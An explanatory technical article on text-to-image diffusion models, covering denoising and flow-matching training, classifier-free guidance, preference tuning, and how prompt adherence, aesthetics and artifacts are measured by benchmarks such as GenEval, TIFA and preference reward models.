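# Failures of text-to-image diffusion models, and which of them preference tuning fixes

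## How text-to-image diffusion models work and how they are tuned

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion from Stability AI, FLUX from Black Forest Labs, ERNIE-Image from Baidu and Krea 2 from Krea. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large collection of captioned images to produce a base model. Base models often omit or mix up parts of the prompt, produce many dull pictures, and deform hands and objects. Most developers therefore use preference tuning, which trains the model further to produce images that get higher scores from people or from a model of their judgment. How well this fixes each weakness depends on what the scores measure and what the model learned in pretraining.

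### Learning to remove noise

A training step begins with an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$. The training program draws a noise level $t$ and an array of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta$ at the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error of that guess:

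$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image, since subtracting the noise from $x_t$ and rescaling gives $x_0$.

Predicting the average minimises squared error, so even an ideal network can only output the mean of all the clean images that might lie behind a noisy one (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). At high noise that mean is a blur, so the sampler generates an image in many small steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image and moves a little way towards that estimate, then starts the next step from the slightly cleaner result. Early steps set the overall structure and later steps add fine detail.

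Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. They first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that shrinks the image to a smaller array (the latent) and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from it. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the latent, and the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and uses 16 channels, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels goes from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000.

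The model's images cannot be better than the autoencoder's reconstructions, as Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the report on Stable Diffusion 3. When they raised the number of latent channels from 4 to 16, a standard measure of pixel accuracy rose from 25.1 to 28.6 decibels. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe rejecting an autoencoder with much stronger compression because it put a hard limit on fine detail. Tuning only the diffusion network does not remove the limits set by the autoencoder.

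### How the prompt enters

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the diffusion network reads these vectors through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from positions in the partly denoised latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, and $d$ is the length of a key. Each image position's query is compared with the key of every word. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. The formula doesn't tie the word "red" to the positions that will become the cup, so the network has to learn that tie from data.

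Stable Diffusion 3, a later model, places text and image vectors in one sequence and lets information flow both ways between them. Esser and colleagues found that this performed better than a cross-attention version of the same kind of network. Text encoders have also become more capable. Krea 2, for example, uses Qwen 3 VL, a model trained on both language and images.

### Flow matching

Most current models replace noise prediction with flow matching, usually in the form known as rectified flow. The mixture now follows a straight line between image and noise,

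$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

with the image (in practice its latent) at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$. The network predicts the velocity along this line, which is the noise minus the image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

To generate, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly steps backwards along the predicted velocity. Straighter paths need fewer steps and accumulate less error.

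Despite its new vocabulary, rectified flow is similar to noise prediction. Given $z_t$, the predicted velocity $v$ gives an estimate of the clean image, $x_0 = z_t - t\,v$. Training still minimizes a squared error, so the best prediction is still an average of the possible targets. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations and found that plain rectified flow ranked below the older noise-prediction recipe. It did better only when they trained more often on intermediate noise levels, where the prediction is hardest. Researchers commonly call both kinds of model "diffusion models", as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

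### Guidance: stronger prompts, harsher colours

Sampling from the trained network as it stands tends to give poor images that match the prompt badly. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program replaces the caption with an empty one some of the time, typically in a tenth of cases, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation the sampler computes both estimates of the clean image, $D(z_t, c)$ with the prompt and $D(z_t, \varnothing)$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

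$$\hat{D} = D(z_t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[D(z_t,c) - D(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

At $w=1$ this is ordinary sampling with the prompt. Larger values push the image further in whatever direction the prompt moved it. (Ho and Salimans write $1+w$ where this formula has $w$, so their unguided setting is zero.)

Bayes' rule explains why this helps. The probability of an image given a prompt is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$, the product of how common the image is and how well the prompt fits it. Guidance roughly raises the second factor to the power $w$. This makes images that fit the prompt loosely less likely relative to those that fit it unmistakably, which reduces variety. The account is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans note, the two estimates come from a neural network and need not correspond to any real classifier. It also implies that guidance has little to amplify when a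 word in the prompt, such as "two", barely changes the network's estimate.

High values of $w$ produce glaring colours. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced the effect to one part of the update. They split the difference $\Delta D = D(z_t,c) - D(z_t,\varnothing)$ into a part parallel to the prompted estimate and a part at right angles to it. When the parallel part $\Delta D^{\parallel}$ points the same way as the estimate, adding it only multiplies the estimate by

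$$1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta D^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert D(z_t,c)\rVert},$$

which acts like turning up the contrast on a screen. If the parallel part is a tenth as long as the estimate and $w$ is 7, the factor is 1.6, and the sampler applies such a factor at every step. In their demonstration, guidance with the parallel part alone raised saturation and barely improved the picture, while the perpendicular part alone improved the picture without the harsh colour. Their full method shrinks the parallel part and adds two further corrections. On Stable Diffusion XL at $w=15$ it cut average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18, with no loss on their measure of image quality.

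Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead attribute oversaturation to a build-up of redundant information in the slowly varying parts of the image. The side effect is undisputed and persists in later models. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports it for a related technique that contrasts a strong model with a weak one, and again finds a large parallel part, 50 to 60 per cent of the update's length.

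### What the pretraining loss fits

Neither loss above contains a term for beauty or for how well an image matches the prompt. A network that minimised either one perfectly would produce each kind of image for a given caption as often as that kind appears with the caption in the training data. If half the photographs captioned "my kitchen" are badly lit, half of the network's kitchens should be badly lit too. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) treats this mismatch between the training objective and human intentions as the starting point for all later tuning.

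Incomplete captions similarly weaken the link between the prompt and the image. People who caption images on the web usually name the main subject and leave out the background, the composition and any visible writing. A photograph of four mugs on a shelf may be captioned "new mugs", and the network can't learn what "four" means from that pair. Esser and colleagues trained two models with the same loss function that differed only in their captions. One used the original captions, and the other used an equal mix of original captions and detailed captions written by another model. The mix raised the overall success rate from 43.3 to 49.8 per cent on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The success rate for giving each of two objects its stated colour rose from 11.8 to 24.8 per cent, and for placing objects correctly from 6.5 to 18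 per cent. Colour accuracy for single objects fell by about three points.

In the same report, Esser and colleagues found that as they made their models larger and trained them longer, the loss on held-out images fell, closely tracking both benchmark scores and human preference. So the loss is a fair guide to general competence. But the training data stayed much the same across these models. A better network fits the same captioned images more closely, which doesn't help where the images are plain or their captions lack detail.

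Deformed hands are a failure to match the training data, whereas a dull picture may match it very well. Almost every hand in a photograph has five fingers, so a perfect fit would eliminate six-fingered hands. But training sums the squared error over the whole latent, and a wrong finger affects only a small part of it, so training probably corrects finger errors only weakly.

Developers can favour beauty earlier, when they choose the training images, but they disagree about how far to go. According to Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the company sorted its images into 10,000 categories, scored each image with an aesthetic model, and showed the model being trained the higher-scoring ones more often during pretraining. Lee and colleagues used such scores only to discard extremely poor images. They argue that deliberate blur wrongly lowers an image's automatic score. They also argue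 that even an undesirable image is useful if its caption describes it accurately, because developers can later steer the model away from what it has learned to recognise.

Base models therefore differ a good deal. Krea advises against generating images directly with its published base model, Krea 2 Raw, and offers it as a starting point for tuning. *Lens* (2026) describes a base model that already follows prompts strictly, with reinforcement learning added to improve quality and reliability.

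### Three failures

Take the prompt "a potter holding two red cups beside a blue vase".

Non-adherence means that the image omits or contradicts something in the prompt. For example, it shows only one cup, or it shows a red vase and blue cups. The wrong colors are a failure of attribute binding, which means matching each attribute to its object. Weak aesthetics means that the image is unattractive, for example because the light is flat or the frame is cluttered. An artifact is a visible defect, such as a sixth finger on the potter's hand or a cup that merges with the vase.

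Failures of adherence, failures of aesthetics and artifacts can each occur alone. A beautifully lit photograph of a potter with perfect hands and three cups instead of two fails only on adherence. A snapshot under a strip light, with the correct two red cups, blue vase and ten ordinary fingers, fails only on aesthetics. If an otherwise faultless picture has an extra finger, its only failure is an artifact. The categories sometimes overlap. Two cups fused into one object are an artifact and arguably also a wrong count. The prompt can also change what counts as a failure, since six fingers are correct on a hand that the prompt describes as six-fingered.

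If a prompt asks for two cups, someone choosing between a beautiful picture with three cups and a plain one with two has to weigh the wrong count against the plainer look. The recorded choice does not show how they weighed these failures.

### From choices to a training signal

The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each image $x$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the chance of a person preferring image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depends only on the difference:

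$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\bigl(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An image that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. To build a reward model, developers train a network to output scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A single score is convenient, but its weakness is that it combines prompt adherence, beauty and freedom from artifacts in whatever proportions the people who made the choices happened to weigh them.

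Raising that number without restraint can ruin a model, because the score is only a stand-in for judgment. Most methods therefore include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The tuned model $\pi$ has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr),$$

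where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before tuning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Ideal tuning re-weights the images that the base model could already produce. Suppose a correct image scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Tuning would then raise a base model's success rate on a prompt from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent, but from 0.01 per cent to only 1.5 per cent. A smaller $\beta$ would lift both figures, but Lai and colleagues warn that it also reduces variety and makes reward hacking more likely, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure does not.

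### Three ways to tune

Supervised tuning, usually the first tuning stage, keeps the pretraining loss but changes the training images. Baidu picked areas that its users care about, including posters, portraits and anime, and collected consistent, high-quality images for each. A language model then rewrote the captions in the styles that users type, from bare keywords to long specifications. Lee and colleagues used a small, hand-picked set and found that beyond a certain size, the quality of the images mattered far more than their number. Because supervised tuning provides only examples to copy, with no bad images for comparison, it can teach a model what a good portrait looks like more directly than it can teach it to avoid drawing a sixth finger.

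Training on preference pairs also uses the rejected image. Each pair holds two images for one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Diffusion-DPO, the best-known method, needs no separate reward model because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the tuned model's probabilities, measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Esser and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 this way as a last step. At 512 pixels, its overall GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.71 and its counting score from 0.66 to 0.73, but its position score fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Baidu's engineers found that the model could satisfy the objective by getting worse and worse at denoising the rejected images. They added terms that hold down the error on both images of a pair, and found that a few tuning steps were then enough.

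Reinforcement learning trains on newly generated images instead of stored pairs. The model generates images for a list of prompts, the images are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a popular version, compares several images generated for the same prompt. The scores may come from a reward model trained on human choices or from a checkable reward, a program that tests stated requirements by counting detected objects or reading rendered text. In *Lens*, which falls between these two approaches, a general-purpose model (GPT-4.1-mini) scores each image generated from a set of 8,406 prompts against a list of criteria. Generating new images for every update takes a lot of compute, and the model improves only on what the scoring method can detect. For example, a reward that only counts red cups does not penalize an image in which the hand holding them has six fingers.

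## How prompt adherence, beauty and artifacts are measured

Researchers measure prompt adherence mostly with automatic tests, because a program can try to check facts such as whether an image shows two red cups. Beauty depends on the viewer, so they measure it with people's choices between images or with models that predict those choices. People can easily spot an artifact such as a sixth finger, but the common automatic tests don't check for one.

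### GenEval

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts. They are written from templates and name objects from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, a photo collection used to train most object detectors.

| Category | Prompts | Example | What an image needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a vase | a vase |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a cup and a vase | both objects |
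| Counting | 80 | a photo of two cups | exactly two cups |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red cup | a cup, classified as red |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cup left of a vase | both objects, with the cup's centre further left |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue vase | both objects, each in its own colour |

The model generates four images per prompt. An object detector then outlines every object it recognises and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally keeps detections above 0.3. For counting, it keeps only those above 0.9, because the detector tends to draw too many boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. To check positions, it compares the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colours, it cuts out the object, makes the background grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting caption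 from options such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a blue cup". CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, with matching ones close together.

An image passes only if it meets every requirement. Each category's score is the share of its images that pass, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores, with easy and hard categories weighted equally. IF-XL, the best model in the original tests, scored 0.61 overall, with 0.97 on single objects, 0.35 on attribute binding and 0.13 on position.

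To check GenEval's verdicts, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images. The verdicts matched the annotators' judgements 83 per cent of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. CLIPScore, an older measure that compares CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image, reached 80 per cent overall but was 22 points below GenEval on counting. GenEval made mistakes because its detector merged overlapping objects of the same kind and performed poorly on clip art, and because background showing through holes in an object caused errors in the colour check. The detector can count people but not their fingers, so extra fingers do not affect the score.

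Pass-or-fail scoring is easy to interpret, but it provides little signal for reinforcement learning when most images fail. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scoring method that gives failed images partial credit, always below 0.5. On 200 test cases, this raised the share of images scoring above zero from 21 to 100 per cent without changing any pass-or-fail verdicts.

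### T2I-CompBench

GenEval's templates leave out most of what people ask for. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged version of T2I-CompBench, has 8,000 prompts in eight groups of 1,000. The groups cover colours, shapes, textures, positions on the picture plane, positions in depth, relations such as "wear" or "talk to", numbers from one to eight, and complex scenes. Each group has 700 prompts for training and 300 for testing.

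Each kind of requirement has its own measuring tool. For attribute binding, the program asks BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, a separate question about each object. If the prompt is "a red cup and a blue vase", an image of a blue cup and a red vase fails both questions, even though it contains both objects and both colours. An object detector checks counts and positions, with a depth estimate for "in front of" and "behind". For complex scenes, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) describes a score that combines CLIP, BLIP and the detector. Because the tools differ, comparing two models on the same kind of requirement is safer than comparing scores across kinds. A score of 0.6 for colour and 0.3 for position wouldn't show that colour is twice as easy.

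### Questions to a vision-language model

A more flexible approach generates the checks from the prompt itself. In the method of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, the language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For the element "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". Another language model answers from the prompt alone, and the program discards questions on which the two models disagree. Of 1,000 remaining questions that people checked, only 7 were unreasonable. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then answers the questions from the generated image. The TIFA score is the share of $N$ answers $\hat a_i$ that match the expected answers $a_i$:

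$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Hu and colleagues' metric had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Their benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, of which only 986 are about counting. A model that always miscounted would lose little in the overall average, so the scores by category are more informative.

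VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), uses only one question, "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no.", with the whole prompt inserted. The score is the model's probability of answering "Yes". This works for any prompt and distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it doesn't show which requirement failed. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), choosing the image with the highest VQAScore from a set of three to nine raised average human ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, for both DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. The paper also lists fine visual detail as a weakness of VQAScore.

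### Averaging the requirements or demanding them all

TIFA gives credit for each requirement, whereas GenEval demands them all. The difference grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose a model meets each of five requirements 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its average over requirements is 90 per cent. The chance that one image meets all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

and with ten requirements it falls to 35 per cent. Someone who needs a usable picture cares about the lower figure. A researcher who wants to know what the model has learned may prefer the average.

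Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, report both. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per requirement and records the vision-language model's probability $p_i$ of the right answer. It then takes an arithmetic and a geometric mean:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean represents success on single requirements, and the geometric mean represents success on the whole prompt. If four requirements each get a probability of 0.99 and the blue vase gets 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.54. A person who expected the image to meet every requirement would give it zero, so even the geometric mean is lenient.

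### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether GenEval's scores still matched human judgments. They collected 23,226 judgments on images from eight models released between 2022 and 2025, with three annotators per image. The annotators answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, which helped distinguish a misshapen cup from a missing one. The table gives results for six of the models, in per cent. Five are diffusion models, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, is the image generator of a general multimodal model from Google.

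| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2, people: single requirements | GenEval 2, people: whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

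GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. It can also change rankings. GenEval puts Qwen-Image six points ahead of Gemini, while people put Gemini slightly ahead. Papers often announce GenEval gains of two or three points, which are far smaller than these errors.

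The drift occurs because the detector stays fixed while the kinds of pictures it checks change. Dining tables in COCO are mostly seen from above, with chairs or people around them. When the 2025 model Bagel, which combines diffusion with a language model, generated a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval failed the image. The rule for positions is also likely to fail a correct image of a suitcase under a table, because the suitcase overlaps the table's bounding box.

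When humans judge the images, the test has little room left to show improvement. All four of the newest models scored at least 94.8 per cent when a language model first added detail to the prompts, a common practice called prompt rewriting.

A later audit also suggests that GenEval fails correct images. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) generated images with the diffusion model FLUX.2-Klein-9B and used a separate checker to decide when to edit or redraw them. GenEval failed 227 of the 2,212 final images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those 227 to be correct, including all 16 failures in the two-object category. The audit covered only one system, relied on a model as the judge, and did not look for wrong images that GenEval had passed.

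### GenEval 2

GenEval 2, the replacement, keeps the templates but makes the prompts harder. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements, or "atoms", from three to ten. Its vocabulary covers 40 objects (half of them outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms.

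Kamath and colleagues had people check each atom, or single requirement, on half of the benchmark. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best whole-prompt score. It met 85.3 per cent of atoms but completed only 35.8 per cent of prompts. Most of the gap arises because a prompt is complete only if every atom is met. If Gemini met each atom independently 84.4 per cent of the time, it would complete about 36 per cent of these prompts, not far from its actual 31 per cent. Some kinds of atom also failed more often than others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 per cent of the time but placed them correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Counts and verbs such as "chasing" were also weak points.

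Scores from 2026 are mostly automatic. Mun and colleagues report a Soft-TIFA geometric mean of 42.1 per cent for FLUX.2-dev and 34.2 for the smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B. FLUX.2-dev scored 95 or 96 per cent on objects and attributes, 74 on positions, 66 on counts and 51 on verbs. Their method of checking and redrawing images raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B to 71.5 per cent, using an average of 13.6 model runs per prompt. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports scores between 32 and 36 for a multimodal model, both before and after further training. These figures are not comparable with the human scores in the table. For Gemini, the geometric mean was 44.6 where people gave 31.0, probably in part because the geometric mean is lenient towards a single failed requirement.

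Soft-TIFA agreed with human judgments somewhat better than its rivals, scoring a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. Kamath and colleagues also tested for drift, which may matter more, by running VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself and less well on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because changes in how images look affect simple questions less. So replacing the detector with a vision-language model slows the drift at best, and the model's scores still need regular checks against human judgments.

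### Where model judges and people disagree

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on a broader set of requirements, including grammar, logic, actions and written text. Gemini and five human annotators each decided whether an image met a stated requirement, in 1,200 cases from ten generators. Gemini agreed with the human majority in 86 per cent of cases, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four in about 95 per cent.

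Of the 168 disagreements, 53 per cent concerned composition and relations (several conditions at once, logical combinations, positions and actions). Another 21 per cent involved borderline visual evidence. Gemini wrongly failed images 95 times and wrongly passed them 73 times. The annotators also disagreed most among themselves on logic, grammar and relations, so part of the problem is that some requirements can be read in two ways.

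These errors largely cancel when the aim is to rank models. Gemini and the annotators ranked the same three generators highest, in the same order, and the rank correlation over all ten was 0.96. Even a much weaker judge, right in 76 per cent of cases, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.90 with the human one. Exact scores are less reliable. Gemini gave FLUX.2-dev 82.5 per cent, compared with 87.5 from the annotators, which dropped it from fourth place to sixth.

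Vision-language judges are more accurate on simple questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge matched human answers on 94.7 per cent of the easy yes-or-no questions, and taking the majority of three answers added only 0.6 points. Images are harder to judge when the prompt specifies what to leave out. The evaluator in *NegT2IBench* (2026) wrongly passed 46 of 600 such images and wrongly failed 31. These errors mostly add noise to a leaderboard, but they are more serious when the judge supplies the reward in training, because training makes any kind of image that it wrongly passes more common.

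### Scores for beauty and overall preference

The LAION aesthetic predictor, released in 2022 by the non-profit organisation LAION, is the simplest of the common scores. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder that predicts how highly people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. Its only input is the image, so the score doesn't depend on whether the picture matches the prompt.

Preference scores also take in the prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed prompts and chose between two generated images. Their reward model, PickScore, multiplies CLIP's vectors for prompt and image,

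$$r(c,x) = \tau\, E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x),$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. Training adjusts both encoders so that the chosen image scores higher, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, took a similar route with paid annotators. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rate adherence, fidelity and harmlessness and then rank the images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, moved to a larger vision-language model and added real photographs and images from newer generators.

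| Score | Built on | Human judgments behind it | Takes the prompt as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ratings of photographs, generated images and logos | no |
| ImageReward | BLIP | about 137,000 comparisons | yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | more than 500,000 choices by app users | yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | about 798,000 choices | yes |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | about 1.17 million comparisons | yes |

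A preference score mixes adherence with beauty, even when the scoring model takes the prompt as input. Mun and colleagues tested a method that checks and redraws images on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. It raised VQAScore, which measures adherence, from 0.856 to 0.896, but lowered two preference scores, ImageReward from 1.206 to 1.038 and HPSv3 from 11.01 to 10.61. In a human comparison the overall differences were not significant, so the drop in the preference scores may overstate how much less people like the redrawn images.

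### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two collections of images, one generated and one real. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

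A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't take prompts into account and can't score a single image. A set of images scores better the more it resembles the reference collection, including that collection's dull pictures, so tuning that makes every picture more polished can raise FID even when people prefer the results. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) adds that features learned for sorting photographs into classes are a poor guide to realism in open-ended pictures.

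### Blind human comparison

Researchers still judge all these scores against human comparisons. Raters see two images for one prompt, without the names of the models, and pick one. With 400 comparisons, an even split has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it takes many votes to establish small differences between models. Results also depend on the question raters are asked. Esser and colleagues asked separately about prompt following, visual appeal and rendered text, rather than combining them in one choice.

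Public arenas such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis collect blind votes from users and convert them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry curve on another scale. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of votes. Arenas keep up with new models and new tastes, but a rating doesn't reveal whether a model wins because it counts correctly or because its light is prettier.

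Vision-language models can also make such choices. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring each image alone with choosing between two images. When the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B compared pairs instead of scoring single images, its agreement with people on generated images rose from 49.1 to 60.5 per cent, and its choices became more consistent between runs. The best judge, a model already trained on human preferences, reached only 67.0 per cent. Automatic judgments of overall preference are thus much less reliable than automatic answers to simple factual questions.

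### Artifacts

No measure of artifacts is as standard as GenEval is for adherence. The most direct method is to ask people. A yes-or-no question, such as the one Kamath and colleagues asked about well-formed objects, shows how many images are defective but not where the defects are. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the faulty spots on about 18,000 images, then trained a network to predict a heat map of defects on new images. Such a detector takes little compute to run, but like GenEval's detector, it is trained on images available at the time, and newer generators may make different mistakes.

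A third option is to use a vision-language model as the judge. In DynEval, the judge first lists the objects in the image and the relations between them, then generates questions about the realism and structure of each. Marjit and colleagues trained two small judges on 250,000 examples from a much larger model, without human ratings. Across 11 benchmarks, the judges' scores correlated better overall with human judgments than those of earlier evaluators did. This overall correlation doesn't show how often the judges detect a specific artifact, such as a sixth finger.

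For other judges, artifacts are one of many grading criteria. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) instructs its model to penalise anatomical errors and rendering faults, but also to consider all factors together before choosing an image, so the choice can't be traced back to the defects. To test whether a general preference score responds to artifacts at all, researchers need pairs of images that differ mainly in the defect.

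Artifact rates also depend on the prompts. A test full of landscapes will produce few malformed hands. A tuned model could also lower its rate by showing fewer hands, for example by drawing them in pockets, so a fair comparison has to count how many hands each model draws.

### Circular evaluation

A score is no longer independent evidence of quality once a model has trained on it, so developers often tune on one preference score and report another. The second score is still not fully independent if both share a bias. Suppose the training score is $s_1 = q + b + e_1$ and the reported score is $s_2 = q + b + e_2$, where $q$ is real quality, $b$ is the shared bias, such as higher scores for saturated colour, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each score. Tuning on $s_1$ can raise $q$, $b$ and $e_1$. Reporting $s_2$ excludes gains in $e_1$, but gains in $b$ still count as quality.

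PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from CLIP on human choices among images from the same period, so they probably share biases. The overlap is even greater when developers train a model directly on the Pick-a-Pic choices and then report its PickScore, since PickScore was trained on data from the same source.

Adherence tests have the same problem, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured its size. The paper compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by reinforcement learning, with GenEval's checks as the reward. Each of 398 new prompts was tested with one image from the tuned model and the best of 16 from the base model, as chosen by a vision-language model. People found the tuned model's image correct for 75.9 per cent of prompts and the base model's for 70.4 per cent, a lead of 5.5 points. The lead was 10.8 points under an automated judge built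 like the reward, which used GenEval's rules and colour check but a different detector. Under a vision-language judge, the base model led by 0.5 points.

The detector judge accepted 90 per cent of the tuned model's images that humans had labelled correct, but only 79 per cent of the base model's, mostly because of prompts with colours. The vision-language judge wrongly accepted 35 per cent of the base model's incorrect images and 19 per cent of the tuned model's. A similar model had picked those base images out of 16, so their mistakes tended to be ones that such models overlook. After correcting for the number of tests in the study, only the vision-language judge's error remained statistically significant. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the model that picks the images, or checking by hand.

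## Stable Diffusion before tuning: why prompts are not followed

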